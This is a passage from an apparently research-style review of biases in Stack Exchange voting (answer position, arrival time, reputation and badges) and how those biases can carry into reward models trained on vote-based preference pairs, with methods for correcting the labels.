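The ideal experiment would move answers up and down the page at random. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, who defined the three biases, instead used an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome.

Dev and colleagues illustrate the method with the effect of education on earnings. People with more ability may study longer and earn more, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of ability and education. But people who live near a college are more likely to attend one. Suppose they study half a year longer on average and earn $1,000 a year more than people who live far away. If living near a college affects earnings only through education, a year of study raises earnings by $2,000 a year.

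For votes, the instruments were the order in which answers arrived and the delay after the question. A late answer tends to have fewer early votes and a lower position than an equally good one that came first. Dev and colleagues divided each page's history at the moment when its answers had received 5% of their eventual votes, and then estimated the effects in two steps:

1. They used arrival order and delay to predict each answer's score and position at that moment.
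2. They estimated how the predicted score and position related to the votes that came afterwards.

Good answers tend to attract votes both early and late. The prediction uses no information about quality, so this tendency should no longer distort the result. Both steps also adjusted for the author's reputation.

The researchers left out Stack Overflow because it was so much larger than the other sites. They used 2017 data from the network's sites on the English language, mathematics and general computing (Super User). The table compares their estimates with those from ordinary regression, which does not adjust for quality.

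| Site | Early votes, ordinary | Early votes, instrumental | Position, ordinary | Position, instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The coefficients don't show whether early votes or position matters more, because votes and places on the page are different units. Ordinary regression estimated the influence of early votes at 1.8 to 2.3 times the instrumental method's estimate. It understated the effect of position by a factor of 1.9 on English and 1.4 on Super User, but on Mathematics the two methods gave nearly the same estimate for position.

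The instrumental-variable estimates shrank when Dev and colleagues counted more of the votes as early. On Super User, the position coefficient fell from 1.21 to 0.63 when the cut-off for early votes moved from 5% to 30% of votes. They conclude that the first few votes have the most influence. Some of the decline could also be because a later cut-off leaves fewer votes to influence.

### Does arrival order affect votes in other ways?

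These estimates are valid only if arrival order and delay affect later votes solely through early votes and position. No statistical test can confirm this, and with two instruments for two suspected causes, there is no extra instrument to check the others against.

The 2016 study offers some support, because arrival order added relatively little to its predictions once the models included an answer's score and place on the page. But arrival order could affect votes in several other ways.

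Experts may answer faster, and Dev and colleagues concede that their adjustment for reputation doesn't fully capture expertise. People who answer late can read the earlier answers and improve on them or just repeat them. Askers may also be more likely to accept an early answer, and in 2017 acceptance would have moved it to the top of the page. The study's measure of position uses only votes, so it misses this advantage.

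The early cut-off is also a problem because on a page whose answers eventually receive 20 votes, the first 5% is a single vote, and some answers may not have been posted when it is cast. If the analysis includes these late answers, they have less time to collect later votes.

The most serious problem is that arrival order partly measures how popular the question is. Only a page with at least eight answers can have an eighth answer, and such pages usually have many visitors, who add votes to all the answers. Dev and colleagues rejected other possible instruments because of this problem, but their model of position does not control for it.

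The paper numbers positions from the top, so first place is 1 and fifth place is 5. On that scale, the positive coefficient for position means that answers further down gain more votes, which is the opposite of position bias. The researchers may have reversed the scale before fitting the model, but they don't say so. If they didn't, differences in page traffic could explain the sign, because the fifth answer to a popular question can easily gain more votes than the top answer to an obscure one.

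The position estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much a top position affects votes. Being larger than the ordinary regression estimates doesn't make them more credible. Lal reviewed published studies that used instrumental variables and found that most had larger estimates than ordinary regression would give. In studies without a randomised instrument, the gap tended to be wider when the instrument was weaker, which suggests that some instruments affected the outcome through something other than the variable being studied. Dev and colleagues report strong instruments, which makes this problem less of a concern but does not rule it out.

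### Gold badges and skill

Dev and colleagues used a separate set of models for reputation. Their instruments measured the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered. Popular questions bring more votes, and so more reputation and badges, without necessarily making the author more skilled.

With these instruments, the estimated effect of gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times the estimate from ordinary regression. It was about twice as large on English as on Mathematics. Dev and colleagues suggest that answer quality is more subjective on English, which may give voters more reason to rely on the author's standing.

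On Mathematics, the coefficients were 0.18 for gold badges, 0.09 for silver and 0.11 for bronze. The models add one to the score and to each badge count, then take logarithms, so going from no gold badges to one multiplies (score + 1) by 2^0.18, or about 1.13. An answer that would otherwise have scored 3 would score about 3.5.

Dev and colleagues conclude that badges influence voters more than the reputation score does. The coefficients don't establish this, because reputation varies over a much wider range. In one version of the Mathematics model, reputation, measured as the total score of an author's earlier posts, had a coefficient of 0.055. Going from 0 to 1,000 would multiply the answer's score plus one by 1,001^0.055, or about 1.46, which is more than a first gold badge would.

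The instruments also cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of badges, because answering popular questions brings both. They do not fully rule out the effect of skill either, because each instrument is a total over all the questions an author has answered and so rises with the number of answers written. Dev and colleagues had rejected that number as an instrument because people may write better answers with practice.

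### When Stack Overflow changed how it breaks ties

The best evidence on position comes from a change in how Stack Overflow ordered answers with equal scores. Until August 2009, the site listed them from oldest to newest, and then it began to order them at random. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) used this change as a natural experiment in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*.

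The study used votes for answers that had the same score as exactly one other answer, on pages without an accepted answer. The sample had about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. Because the scores were tied, the higher position could not reflect a higher score.

On pages with 15 answers, the older of two tied answers won about 45% of the votes when it was always first of the two, and 35% when the order was random. Being listed first thus raised its chance of getting the vote by nearly 30%. Under random ordering, it was still first about half the time, so its share when second must have been about 25%:

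(45% + 25%) / 2 = 35%

The higher place was therefore worth about 20 percentage points, close to the 19 points for first place in the 2020 choice model, using that model's values for an answer labelled "most popular". But the Stack Overflow figure compares two tied answers that may be anywhere on the page, so it doesn't directly measure the advantage of the top spot.

On these long pages, the newer answer won most of the votes even when it was listed second, though being second reduced its lead. It had reached the same score in less time, so readers may have had good reason to prefer it.

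The 30% figure is an upper limit, because the effect of position increased with the number of answers. This may explain why Oktay, Taylor and Jensen's earlier analysis of the same change found no significant effect. According to Burghardt and colleagues, that analysis apparently combined all pages, most of which have few answers.

Any differences between the site's users in 2008 and 2014 could also have affected the comparison. The researchers checked for this by looking only at votes from within six months of the change, and reached the same conclusions.

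### Invented scores on an imitation page

The same team built a mock Stack Exchange page and paid people on Mechanical Turk to choose the best answer to each of ten questions. The questions came from the network's site for English learners, and each appeared with its two or eight oldest answers. Some participants saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw the answers sorted by random scores, highest first, with a false statement that the scores reflected earlier participants' choices. The analysis covered 270 people in the first group and 228 in the second.

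When scores were visible, people chose an answer from the top half of the page 58% of the time if there were two answers and 68% of the time if there were eight. The order was random, so these answers were no better on average than the rest. Without scores, people still favoured the top of a list of eight, but they slightly preferred the second of two answers. The researchers could not explain that preference.

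The size of the score had no detectable effect after controlling for position. But the answer with the highest score was always at the top, so the experiment could not fully separate the effects of score and position. The scores may have worked partly by directing attention, since participants moved their mouse over lower answers about 5% less often when scores were visible.

Burghardt and colleagues then compared these choices with real votes on the network's non-technical sites. The top answer's share of votes was almost the same as in the experiment on pages with two answers, but higher on pages with eight. They conclude that on most pages, position affects an answer's popularity more than quality does.

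The resemblance between vote totals in the experiment and on the real sites is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. If the top answer gets 58% of real votes, its advantage could come entirely from its position or entirely from being better. The real sites sort answers by real votes, which contain at least some information about quality, so matching totals don't show that the causes match.

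### When people read every answer

*The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) found no position bias in an experiment with 91 people. Participants saw three Python questions, each with three answers in random order, and rated each answer's helpfulness on a seven-point scale. One group also saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 on the answers, from top to bottom.

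Moving an answer one place down the page changed its rating by an estimated 0.02 points (p = 0.78), and showing scores changed ratings by 0.00 (p = 0.997). By comparison, adding blocks of explanatory comments to the code raised ratings by about 1.5 points among less experienced programmers.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the natural experiment. Figl and colleagues told participants to read and rate every answer, whereas people on the real site can vote for the first answer that works and leave. If position matters mainly because it determines which answers people read, having participants read every answer should remove most of the effect.

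The researchers suggest that participants didn't need shortcuts with only three answers to compare. They had also written the answers to produce similar results, and a sample of 91 could miss a small bias. They also note that a larger experiment by Van Der Linden and others found, by contrast, that features such as upvotes did influence which snippets developers chose.

Participants also rated how much they relied on seven features of the real Stack Overflow. The asker's acceptance of an answer ranked first, with an average of 67 out of 100, and the author's reputation ranked last, with 21. The high rating for acceptance is consistent with the 2016 study, in which accepted answers received extra votes.

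### Which bias matters most

Position bias is the best-documented voting bias on Stack Overflow, and it is strongest on pages with many answers. It probably matters most when several of those answers work. The size of the displayed score seems to have little effect on votes, except by determining the order of answers and drawing attention to the top ones.

The evidence on reputation is less certain. The estimates suggest that an author's reputation affects votes more on questions about language than on questions about mathematics, which fits the idea that voters rely on reputation when they find quality hard to judge. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Stack Overflow, where readers can often test an answer by running its code.

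On a page with only two or three answers, an early answer's extra time to collect votes may matter more than its position. No study has isolated this effect. Researchers could measure it by using the dates in the public vote records to count only votes cast after both answers were posted. This would remove the earlier answer's extra voting time, but not the lead and higher position it gained during that time.

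A page with 15 answers can yield 105 preference pairs, compared with three for a page with three answers. Unless the dataset builder limits the number of pairs per question, pages with many answers, where position bias is strongest, will contribute far more than their share.

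## Whether errors in the votes reach the trained model

A reward model takes the text of the answers as input, but not their history on the page, so voting errors can bias it only if they correlate with something in the text. Other errors mostly cancel out over many pairs of answers.

### Errors that cancel out

Write σ(d) for the Bradley-Terry probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between two rewards. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of the same kind, and the better answer has more votes in a share p of them. The average penalty is then

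−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the better answer wins 75% of the pairs, the model learns a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average penalty is lowest there, at 0.56, compared with 0.69 for no gap and 0.63 for a gap of 2, so training discourages gaps that are too small or too large.

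Suppose the better answer would win every pair if the labels were perfect, but some labels are reversed at random, regardless of what the answers contain.

| Labels reversed by chance | Pairs the better answer wins | Learned gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap shrinks but stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so the model still puts the better answer first. Random errors mainly increase the number of pairs needed for training. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves any preference they contain, and detecting a weak preference at half its strength takes roughly four times as many pairs. Stack Exchange has millions of pairs, which helps explain how the largest *WorldPM* model could get better at recognising working code from labels that nobody had checked.

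### Errors that leave a trace in the text

Brief answers that win votes by arriving within minutes are a different case. If they beat fuller, better answers that arrive later in 60% of pairs, the same formula gives a gap of ln 1.5 (about 0.41) in favour of the brief answer. That gap fits the labels best, so more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The strength of the effect depends on how well the text predicts which answer was posted first. In the next table, the two answers in each pair are equally good, and the earlier one has more votes in 70% of pairs. The rows differ only in how often the shorter answer is also the earlier one.

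| Briefer answer came first | Briefer answer has more votes | Learned gap in favour of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |

The votes are equally biased in every row. In the top row, though, length doesn't predict which answer came first, so the bias acts like random error.

### What the text gives away about timing

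Length is one possible clue to when an answer was posted. A late answer may also mention other answers ("the accepted answer no longer works"), name a recent software version or include a dated update. An early one may use old syntax, such as the print statement from Python 2. Clues about versions do the most harm because they link timing to correctness. If answers written for old software continue to have more votes than newer ones, a reward model can learn to score outdated code higher.

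No published study appears to have tested how well a model can tell from the text alone which of two answers came first. Researchers who predict accepted answers have found timing useful, but they gave it to their models directly, so their results don't show that a model could infer it from the wording. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) includes each answer's age as a feature because the accepted answer is often the fastest of several that are good enough. Omondiagbe and colleagues found that the delay between question and answer was among the features that best distinguished accepted answers.

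*KARMA* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from Reddit. It trained a reward model on reactions to posts, then trained a version that also received the date, the time and the name of the community. The extra information improved predictions on held-out Reddit data, so the text alone had not revealed all of it. *KARMA* added all three details at once, so its results can't show how much the timing contributed.

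When the researchers trained a language model using the reward model that predicted reactions more accurately, the language model's gains on other tasks were smaller. They conclude that accuracy at predicting reactions is not a sufficient guide to how useful a reward model will be.

### Length as a learned preference

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much reward models rely on length. One of its three datasets contained 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes, and the longer answer had more votes in 59.6% of the pairs. By the formula above, length alone would justify a gap of 0.39, almost the same size as the invented gap for brevity but in the opposite direction. If a head start does favour brief answers, voters' preference for fuller ones outweighs it on average.

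The reward model matched the votes on 70% of held-out pairs. When the researchers generated eight answers to each question, the correlation between answer length and reward averaged 0.55.

They then used the reward model to train a language model by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In this method, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. The average length of the model's answers grew from 203 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 257.

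To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On Stack Exchange, 53.4% of the gain remained, versus 27.2% on a set of artificial conversations and 2.0% on WebGPT, where people had compared answers to general questions. This model thus learned more besides length from votes than from the hired annotators' choices. The researchers caution that the Stack Exchange answers were already near the maximum length, so they had little room to grow.

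The vote-based reward had no visible advantage over a simple rule based on length. The team replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being close to 250 tokens long. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 59% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained on the vote-based reward. The judges may have favoured length themselves, and nobody ran any code.

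The team also balanced the Stack Exchange data so that the longer answer won half the time at each difference in length. The reward model's agreement with held-out votes fell from 70% to 61.9%, and the correlation between length and reward almost disappeared. But when another model was trained with the balanced reward, judges preferred its answers, which averaged only 148 tokens, to those from standard training 57% of the time. Balancing made the reward model more useful for training even though it predicted votes less accurately, as one would expect from the circularity objection.

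A preference for length can be reasonable, since a longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one misses. It becomes a problem when a model can raise its score by adding words that don't help. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists length among the surface features that reward models tend to overvalue, along with paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

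### Votes and machine-written answers

A reward model trained on forum answers has to score text from another model, which may look quite different from those answers. Rosset and colleagues tested this with a model of about 220 million parameters, trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes.

In one test, ChatGPT wrote two answers to the same search query, one using relevant passages and the other using only passages that had little to do with the query. The upvotes-only model scored the answer based on relevant passages higher in just 30.9% of pairs, much worse than guessing, and in only 19.4% when it was given the relevant passages too. In a separate test on 500 difficult research questions, its scores matched the majority preference of human judges on 38.3% of answer pairs.

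The researchers kept the vote pairs and added five other kinds, most of them involving machine-written answers:

- An answer to the question beats a popular answer to a related question.
- A ChatGPT answer written with search results beats one written without them.
- A sound answer beats a version in which ChatGPT has planted believable errors.
- An answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
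- A combination of the two highest-voted answers beats an answer with fewer votes.

The table shows the results as each kind was added in turn. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the gains did not come from longer training.

| Training pairs | Ranked the well-grounded answer higher | Agreed with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 30.9% | 38.3% |
| + related questions | 52.8% | 34.2% |
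| + search results | 82.3% | 56.5% |
| + planted errors | 76.0% | not reported |
| + relevant passages | 91.4% | 65.9% |
| + combined answers | 92.8% | 66.8% |

Both measures improved most when the model trained on the search-result pairs, which were the first to contain machine-written answers. Accuracy on the grounding test had passed 80% before the model trained on pairs like those in the test.

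Rosset and colleagues blame the original failure on the different style of machine-written answers, noise in the votes and a shortage of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. People rarely post off-topic answers there, so a model can learn to predict the votes without learning to detect whether an answer addresses the question. The pairs from related questions corrected this. On a task that mixed each question's own answers with about 40 from related questions, the mean reciprocal rank of the top-voted answer rose from 0.31 to 0.64. Hugging Face's much larger vote-trained reward model scored only 0.27.

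The vote labels stayed the same throughout. That points to missing kinds of examples, more than to wrong votes, as the main problem.

### Running the code after training

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on correctness, because its coding benchmarks run the code the model writes. The researchers trained separate copies of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 14 preference datasets. For this comparison they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the datasets.

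| Preference data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 45.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2, another set of forum votes | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024, users' choices between chatbots | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback, detailed ratings by a language model | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 61.0 |

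Training on Stack Exchange votes made the model more truthful but lowered its coding score by 5.5 points. Training on Chatbot Arena data lowered the score even further, although its labels come from direct comparisons, where no answer has an early lead in votes. The drop after training on Stack Exchange votes therefore doesn't prove that those votes favour bad code.

The training method also mattered. When the researchers cut the Stack Exchange data to 60,908 pairs, DPO lowered the starting model's coding score to 42.4, while PPO, with a reward model trained on the same pairs, raised it slightly to 46.4. Wrong labels therefore cannot fully explain the drop under DPO. DPO may pull the model towards the style of forum answers, with their fragments of code, whereas PPO works with answers that the model writes itself. PPO also scored higher than DPO on coding with the other four datasets, though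 by only 0.5 points with Chatbot Arena.

In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues added Stack Exchange and four other datasets to UltraFeedback. This raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but a 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 73.6 to 73.9. The gap between the two models was widest on reasoning, which consists mostly of code. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to fit noise in the vote-based Stack Exchange pairs. In *WorldPM*, however, the largest model gained most from votes.

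They also used these reward models to train language models. In all four comparisons, the language model scored 0.9 to 4.0 points lower on coding when its reward model was trained on the mixture than when it was trained on UltraFeedback alone. Any of the added datasets could be responsible.

The experiments by Singhal and Ivison are now mainly of historical interest because both used Llama models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. Newer comparisons tend to leave out forum votes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five preference datasets, chosen because they appear often in papers and on dataset sites, and none consists of forum votes.

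### Why selection magnifies a learned error

A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect once developers use the model to choose answers. Suppose a code assistant writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose also that one answer in ten has some feature, such as a needlessly long explanation, and that the reward model overrates it so much that an answer with the feature always beats one without. The chance that the final answer has it is

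1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

The feature has gone from 10% of the answers that the assistant writes to 81% of those that users see.

PPO can magnify a bias even further. It seeks the highest average reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution to this problem, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / λ)

A reward gap of d therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d / λ). Singhal and colleagues used a λ of 0.04. At that value, if the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the invented gap of 0.41 in favour of brevity would lead the trained model to favour the brief one by about 25,000 to 1, although the brief answers had won only 60% of the pairs. With a λ of 0.12, which they also tried, the odds would be about 29 to 1. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal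 solution, but it moves in that direction.

Selection amplifies correct preferences in the same way, which is why it is useful. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, average performance rose by 5.8 to 10.3 points. But sometimes an answer can have the overrated feature or be correct, but not both. If the learned bonus for the feature is then larger than the one for correctness, stronger selection produces more wrong answers.

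In a 2024 experiment on Python questions, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk used their pairwise reward model, the more accurate of their two, to train a language model with 125 million parameters. The language model began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. Training with the less accurate reward model was stable.

Even the stable version barely changed the scores. A measure of similarity in meaning to the human answers rose from 0.948 to 0.949, and two of the three measures of shared wording fell slightly. The researchers judged by hand whether the answers to 100 questions were useful, but they used those judgements to compare ways of scoring answers. They do not report whether training on votes produced more useful answers.

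The incoherent text was probably unrelated to who posted first. The reward model had learned to tell human answers from a weak model's ordinary attempts, and that training may not have taught it to judge the odd text a model produces when optimized for a high score.

### Filtering code by GitHub stars

Developers also use popularity earlier, when they choose which code to train a model on. GitHub, the largest site for sharing software projects, lets users give a project a star, and many teams have treated stars as a sign of quality.

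*SantaCoder* (2023) tested stars as a quality filter by training one version of its 1.1-billion-parameter model for Python, Java and JavaScript only on projects with at least five stars. The filter removed more than 60% of the data. The share of programming problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts dropped by 3–6%. Its accuracy at filling in a missing line of code exactly also fell, from 64% to 54% in Java, 61% to 57% in JavaScript and 42% to 37% in Python. The paper suggests that having less data was not the only cause, because the model fell behind early in training.

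*OpenCoder* (2024) repeats the comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters, and the model trained on unfiltered data again did better. The model trained on starred projects was better at predicting its own training data. The researchers suspect that code with stars is better on average but less varied, and that the loss of variety hurt the model more than the higher quality helped. If so, a popularity count can be related to quality and still be a poor way to filter training data.

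These results don't carry over directly to vote labels. A star filter removes code, whereas a preference pair keeps both answers and ranks them. Stars also mean several things, since developers give them to show appreciation, to bookmark a project or because they use it (*What's in a GitHub Star?*, 2018). Projects tend to get more stars right after their release, when they are new and visible.

Filtering projects by stars has continued despite the evidence against it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) took software changes and bug reports only from projects with more than 10 stars, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) required at least 10 stars for the code its developers collected themselves. *Seed-Coder* (2025) instead used a language model to rate code files, trained a smaller model on the ratings and removed roughly the worst 10% of files.

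### A vote-trained model on newer tests of code

*Themis* provides the most recent evidence on a reward model trained on a large number of votes. Its benchmark uses about 8,900 pairs of code samples to test models including the 72-billion-parameter *WorldPM*, fine-tuned on the RLHFlow preference data. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| What makes one sample better | *WorldPM* 72B | Nvidia's Nemotron 70B | *Themis* 32B |
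|---|---|---|---|
| It works correctly | 86.0 | 88.8 | 94.3 |
| It runs faster | 60.7 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| It uses less memory | 63.7 | 66.4 | 95.2 |
| It is easier to read and maintain | 70.4 | 65.8 | 87.6 |
| It is more secure | 68.5 | 73.3 | 94.6 |

The *WorldPM* scores are consistent with voters noticing whether code works but often missing slowness and security flaws. However, Nvidia's general-purpose reward model has almost the same pattern of scores, and most of the other models in the comparison are also much weaker outside correctness, so the weakness is not unique to models trained on votes. The *Themis* models do better partly because their training pairs have separate labels for each kind of quality. They also have an advantage on this test because the researchers collected some of the training pairs and some of the test pairs by the same method, though from different projects.

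### Telling the causes apart

These failures have different remedies, so it matters which ones come from early visibility. If all the answers to a question had appeared at once, in random order, errors due to early visibility would disappear, but errors due to voters' tastes would remain. Failures caused by the shift to machine-written text would remain even if every vote label were right.

By this standard, the preference for length seems to reflect taste, and the poor ranking of ChatGPT's answers seems to result from a shift. The loss in coding under DPO is harder to classify because the choice of method changed the outcome so much. None of the experiments isolates the effect of early visibility or rules it out.

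Researchers could check whether the effect of answer timing on votes has reached an existing reward model, without training a new one. They would need pairs of Stack Overflow answers in which one passes a set of tests and the other fails, with the passing answer posted first in half of the pairs. If the reward model scores the passing answer higher 80% of the time when it was posted first but only 60% when it was posted second, the effect of timing may have reached the model. Later answers might also be harder to judge from their text, so the researchers should give the same pairs to a reward model that never trained on votes. A much smaller difference in that model would point to the votes as the source.

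## Correcting vote labels or replacing them

Dataset builders who suspect that early answers have inflated scores can try to correct for the head start. The simplest correction requires only scores and posting times, while the most ambitious requires each answer's position on the page at the time of each vote. All such corrections are meant to estimate what readers would have approved of under fairer conditions, so developers who want correct or secure code also need labels from other sources.

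### Keeping a pair only when the later answer wins

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used posting times to build the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments on subjects from cooking to legal advice. They kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. An earlier comment may score higher because more people saw it, but a later comment that scores higher has done so despite having less time to be seen. One line of the documentation states the rule backwards, but the introduction and the time-gap field both confirm that the later comment must have the higher score.

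Here is how the filter would work on four invented answers to one question:

| Answer | Time after the question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 42 |
| B | 3 hours | 7 |
| C | 2 days | 15 |
| D | 1 year | 9 |

Ordinary vote labels would yield six pairs, but the age filter leaves two, C over B and D over B. Answer A drops out of the dataset despite its 42 votes because every other answer came later and scored lower. It may well be the best answer on the page, but under this rule an answer can only beat earlier ones, so the first answer to a question can never win a pair.

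The filter can still make the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose the better answer comes first in half of all pairs, and it gets more votes 90% of the time when it comes first but only 60% of the time when it comes second. Out of 100 pairs, vote labels are correct for 45 + 30 = 75. The filter keeps only the 35 pairs in which the second answer got more votes. The second answer is better in 30 of these, so 86% of the remaining labels are correct. However, the filter discards the other 65 pairs, 45 of which had correct labels.

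A less obvious drawback is that the later answer wins every remaining pair, so any clue to timing in the text now predicts the label. In the earlier example, the shorter of two equally good answers came first in 75% of pairs, and the model learned a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of brevity from ordinary votes. If length affects votes only through timing, the longer answer wins 75% of the pairs that survive the filter, and the learned gap is ln 3, or 1.10, in favour of length, so the filter reverses the bias and more than doubles it. Balancing the pairs by length would remove that clue, but phrases like "the accepted answer no longer works" would still indicate which answer came later.

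The method also assumes that posting late never helps an answer. Until at least 2021, an asker on Stack Overflow could move a late answer to the top of the page by accepting it. A late author can also copy the best parts of earlier answers. According to Stanford's documentation, visible scores also influence voters, so the labels may differ from what people would choose independently, and the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

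Models trained on SHP predict about 72% of its held-out labels. The documentation recommends using only pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs per post. On the cooking forum, this improved predictions for most test pairs, including those with narrow gaps. But the test pairs went through the same age filter as the training pairs, so these results don't show whether the filter made the labels more accurate.

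A larger version, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds pairs from Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow. Ivison and colleagues found that training on *SHP-2* lowered a model's coding score almost as much as training on ordinary Stack Exchange votes did. The comparison is rough because *SHP-2* also contains Reddit comments, but it provides no evidence that an age filter prevents the drop in coding score.

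### Counting only votes from the period both answers share

A builder who has the date of each vote can ignore the votes that an early answer collected before its rival was posted. Suppose answer A has 42 votes and answer C, posted later, has 15. If 33 of A's votes came before C was posted, C leads 15 to 9 in votes cast since then. The age filter would have discarded this pair because C still has fewer votes in total.

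This recount is possible because Stack Exchange's public data dump, a downloadable copy of much of its database, lists individual votes with their dates. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) used the dump to count the votes that posts received in their first five weeks, to see whether the typical post had changed after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant change in votes.

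A dataset builder could likewise compare the votes each answer received in its first five weeks. That would give both answers equal time to collect votes, but the first answer may have had no competition for some of its five weeks, and the question may have had more visitors when it was new.

Counting votes from the shared period avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove the advantage of position. In the example, A was already at the top with 33 votes when C arrived. C then gained 15 votes to A's 9 despite its lower position, which is strong evidence that readers prefer it. If A had gained more votes, its position might have been the reason. A cautious builder would trust the labels that favour the later answer and treat the others as uncertain, although this would bring back some of the age filter's bias towards late answers.

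The recount also leaves fewer votes. Most pages have few already, and in many comparisons involving a late answer, only a handful will have come after both answers were posted. The number drops further if the builder counts only votes cast after the last edit to either answer.

Several gaps in the data limit what a recount can do:

- **Time of day.** The dump gives the date of each vote but not the hour. If two answers appeared on the same day, nobody can tell which of that day's votes came before the second one.
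- **Voters.** The company's public data leaves out "voting behavior", according to Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016). Researchers therefore can't tell whether the same people voted on both answers.
- **Views.** The dump has a total view count for each question, but none for each answer.
- **Order on the page.** The dump doesn't record the order in which readers saw the answers. A builder can estimate it by adding up the votes to date and applying the sorting rules of the time, but can't recover how the site broke ties, which readers chose a different order, or how far they scrolled.

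The online Data Explorer doesn't fill these gaps either, although a user on Meta Stack Exchange points out that it has more tables than the downloadable dump.

### Weighting votes by the chance that readers saw the answer

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, because people click on high results partly because they see them first. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proposed giving more weight to clicks on results that fewer people see. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains the method in terms of the probability that a user looks at a given position, called its propensity. The same idea applied to votes gives

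weighted votes = the sum of 1 / p over all votes

where p is the probability that a reader saw the answer in the position it held when the vote came in. If N readers visit the page, a share p of them see the answer and a share q of those approve, then it gets about N × p × q votes. Dividing by p leaves N × q, the number of votes it would have had if everyone had seen it.

Suppose 100 people read a page with two answers:

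| Answer | Position | Readers who see it | Votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 90% | 45 | 45 / 0.9 = 50 |
| B | second | 30% | 20 | 20 / 0.3 = 67 |

A has more than twice as many votes as B, but B ranks higher after weighting. Two-thirds of the people who saw B approved of it, compared with half of those who saw A.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of p. If more than 40% of readers saw B, A would win after all. Joachims and colleagues report that their method tolerates some error in these probabilities, but they developed it for systems that log what users see and click, and the data dump has no such logs.

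Weighting also magnifies random variation. A single vote at a position that only 5% of readers reach counts as 20. If votes arrive independently at random, B's lead of 17 weighted votes has a standard error of about 17, so the labelled winner could easily be wrong.

The method also assumes that the people who see an answer are a fair sample of all readers, but many people look at the second answer because the first one failed for them. They may have a newer version of the software or a harder form of the problem. How many people scroll down also depends on how good the first answer is, so no single value of p for second place can be right for every page.

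Finally, some people may vote for the top answer because they trust the ranking. Dividing by p corrects for answers that readers never saw, but not for votes that an answer gained by being first. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes a correction that also subtracts an amount for this trust.

### Inferring quality from votes and rank

An algorithm by Burghardt and colleagues makes a similar correction for pages with two answers. They call it RAICR, short for Rectifying Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking. It reverses their choice model, with the same r for random voting, p for picking the top answer regardless of quality (not the chance of seeing it, as in the last formula) and s for the share of unbiased readers who prefer a given answer. If an answer receives a share x of the votes while it is on top, then

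s = (x − r/2 − (1 − r)p) / ((1 − r)(1 − p))

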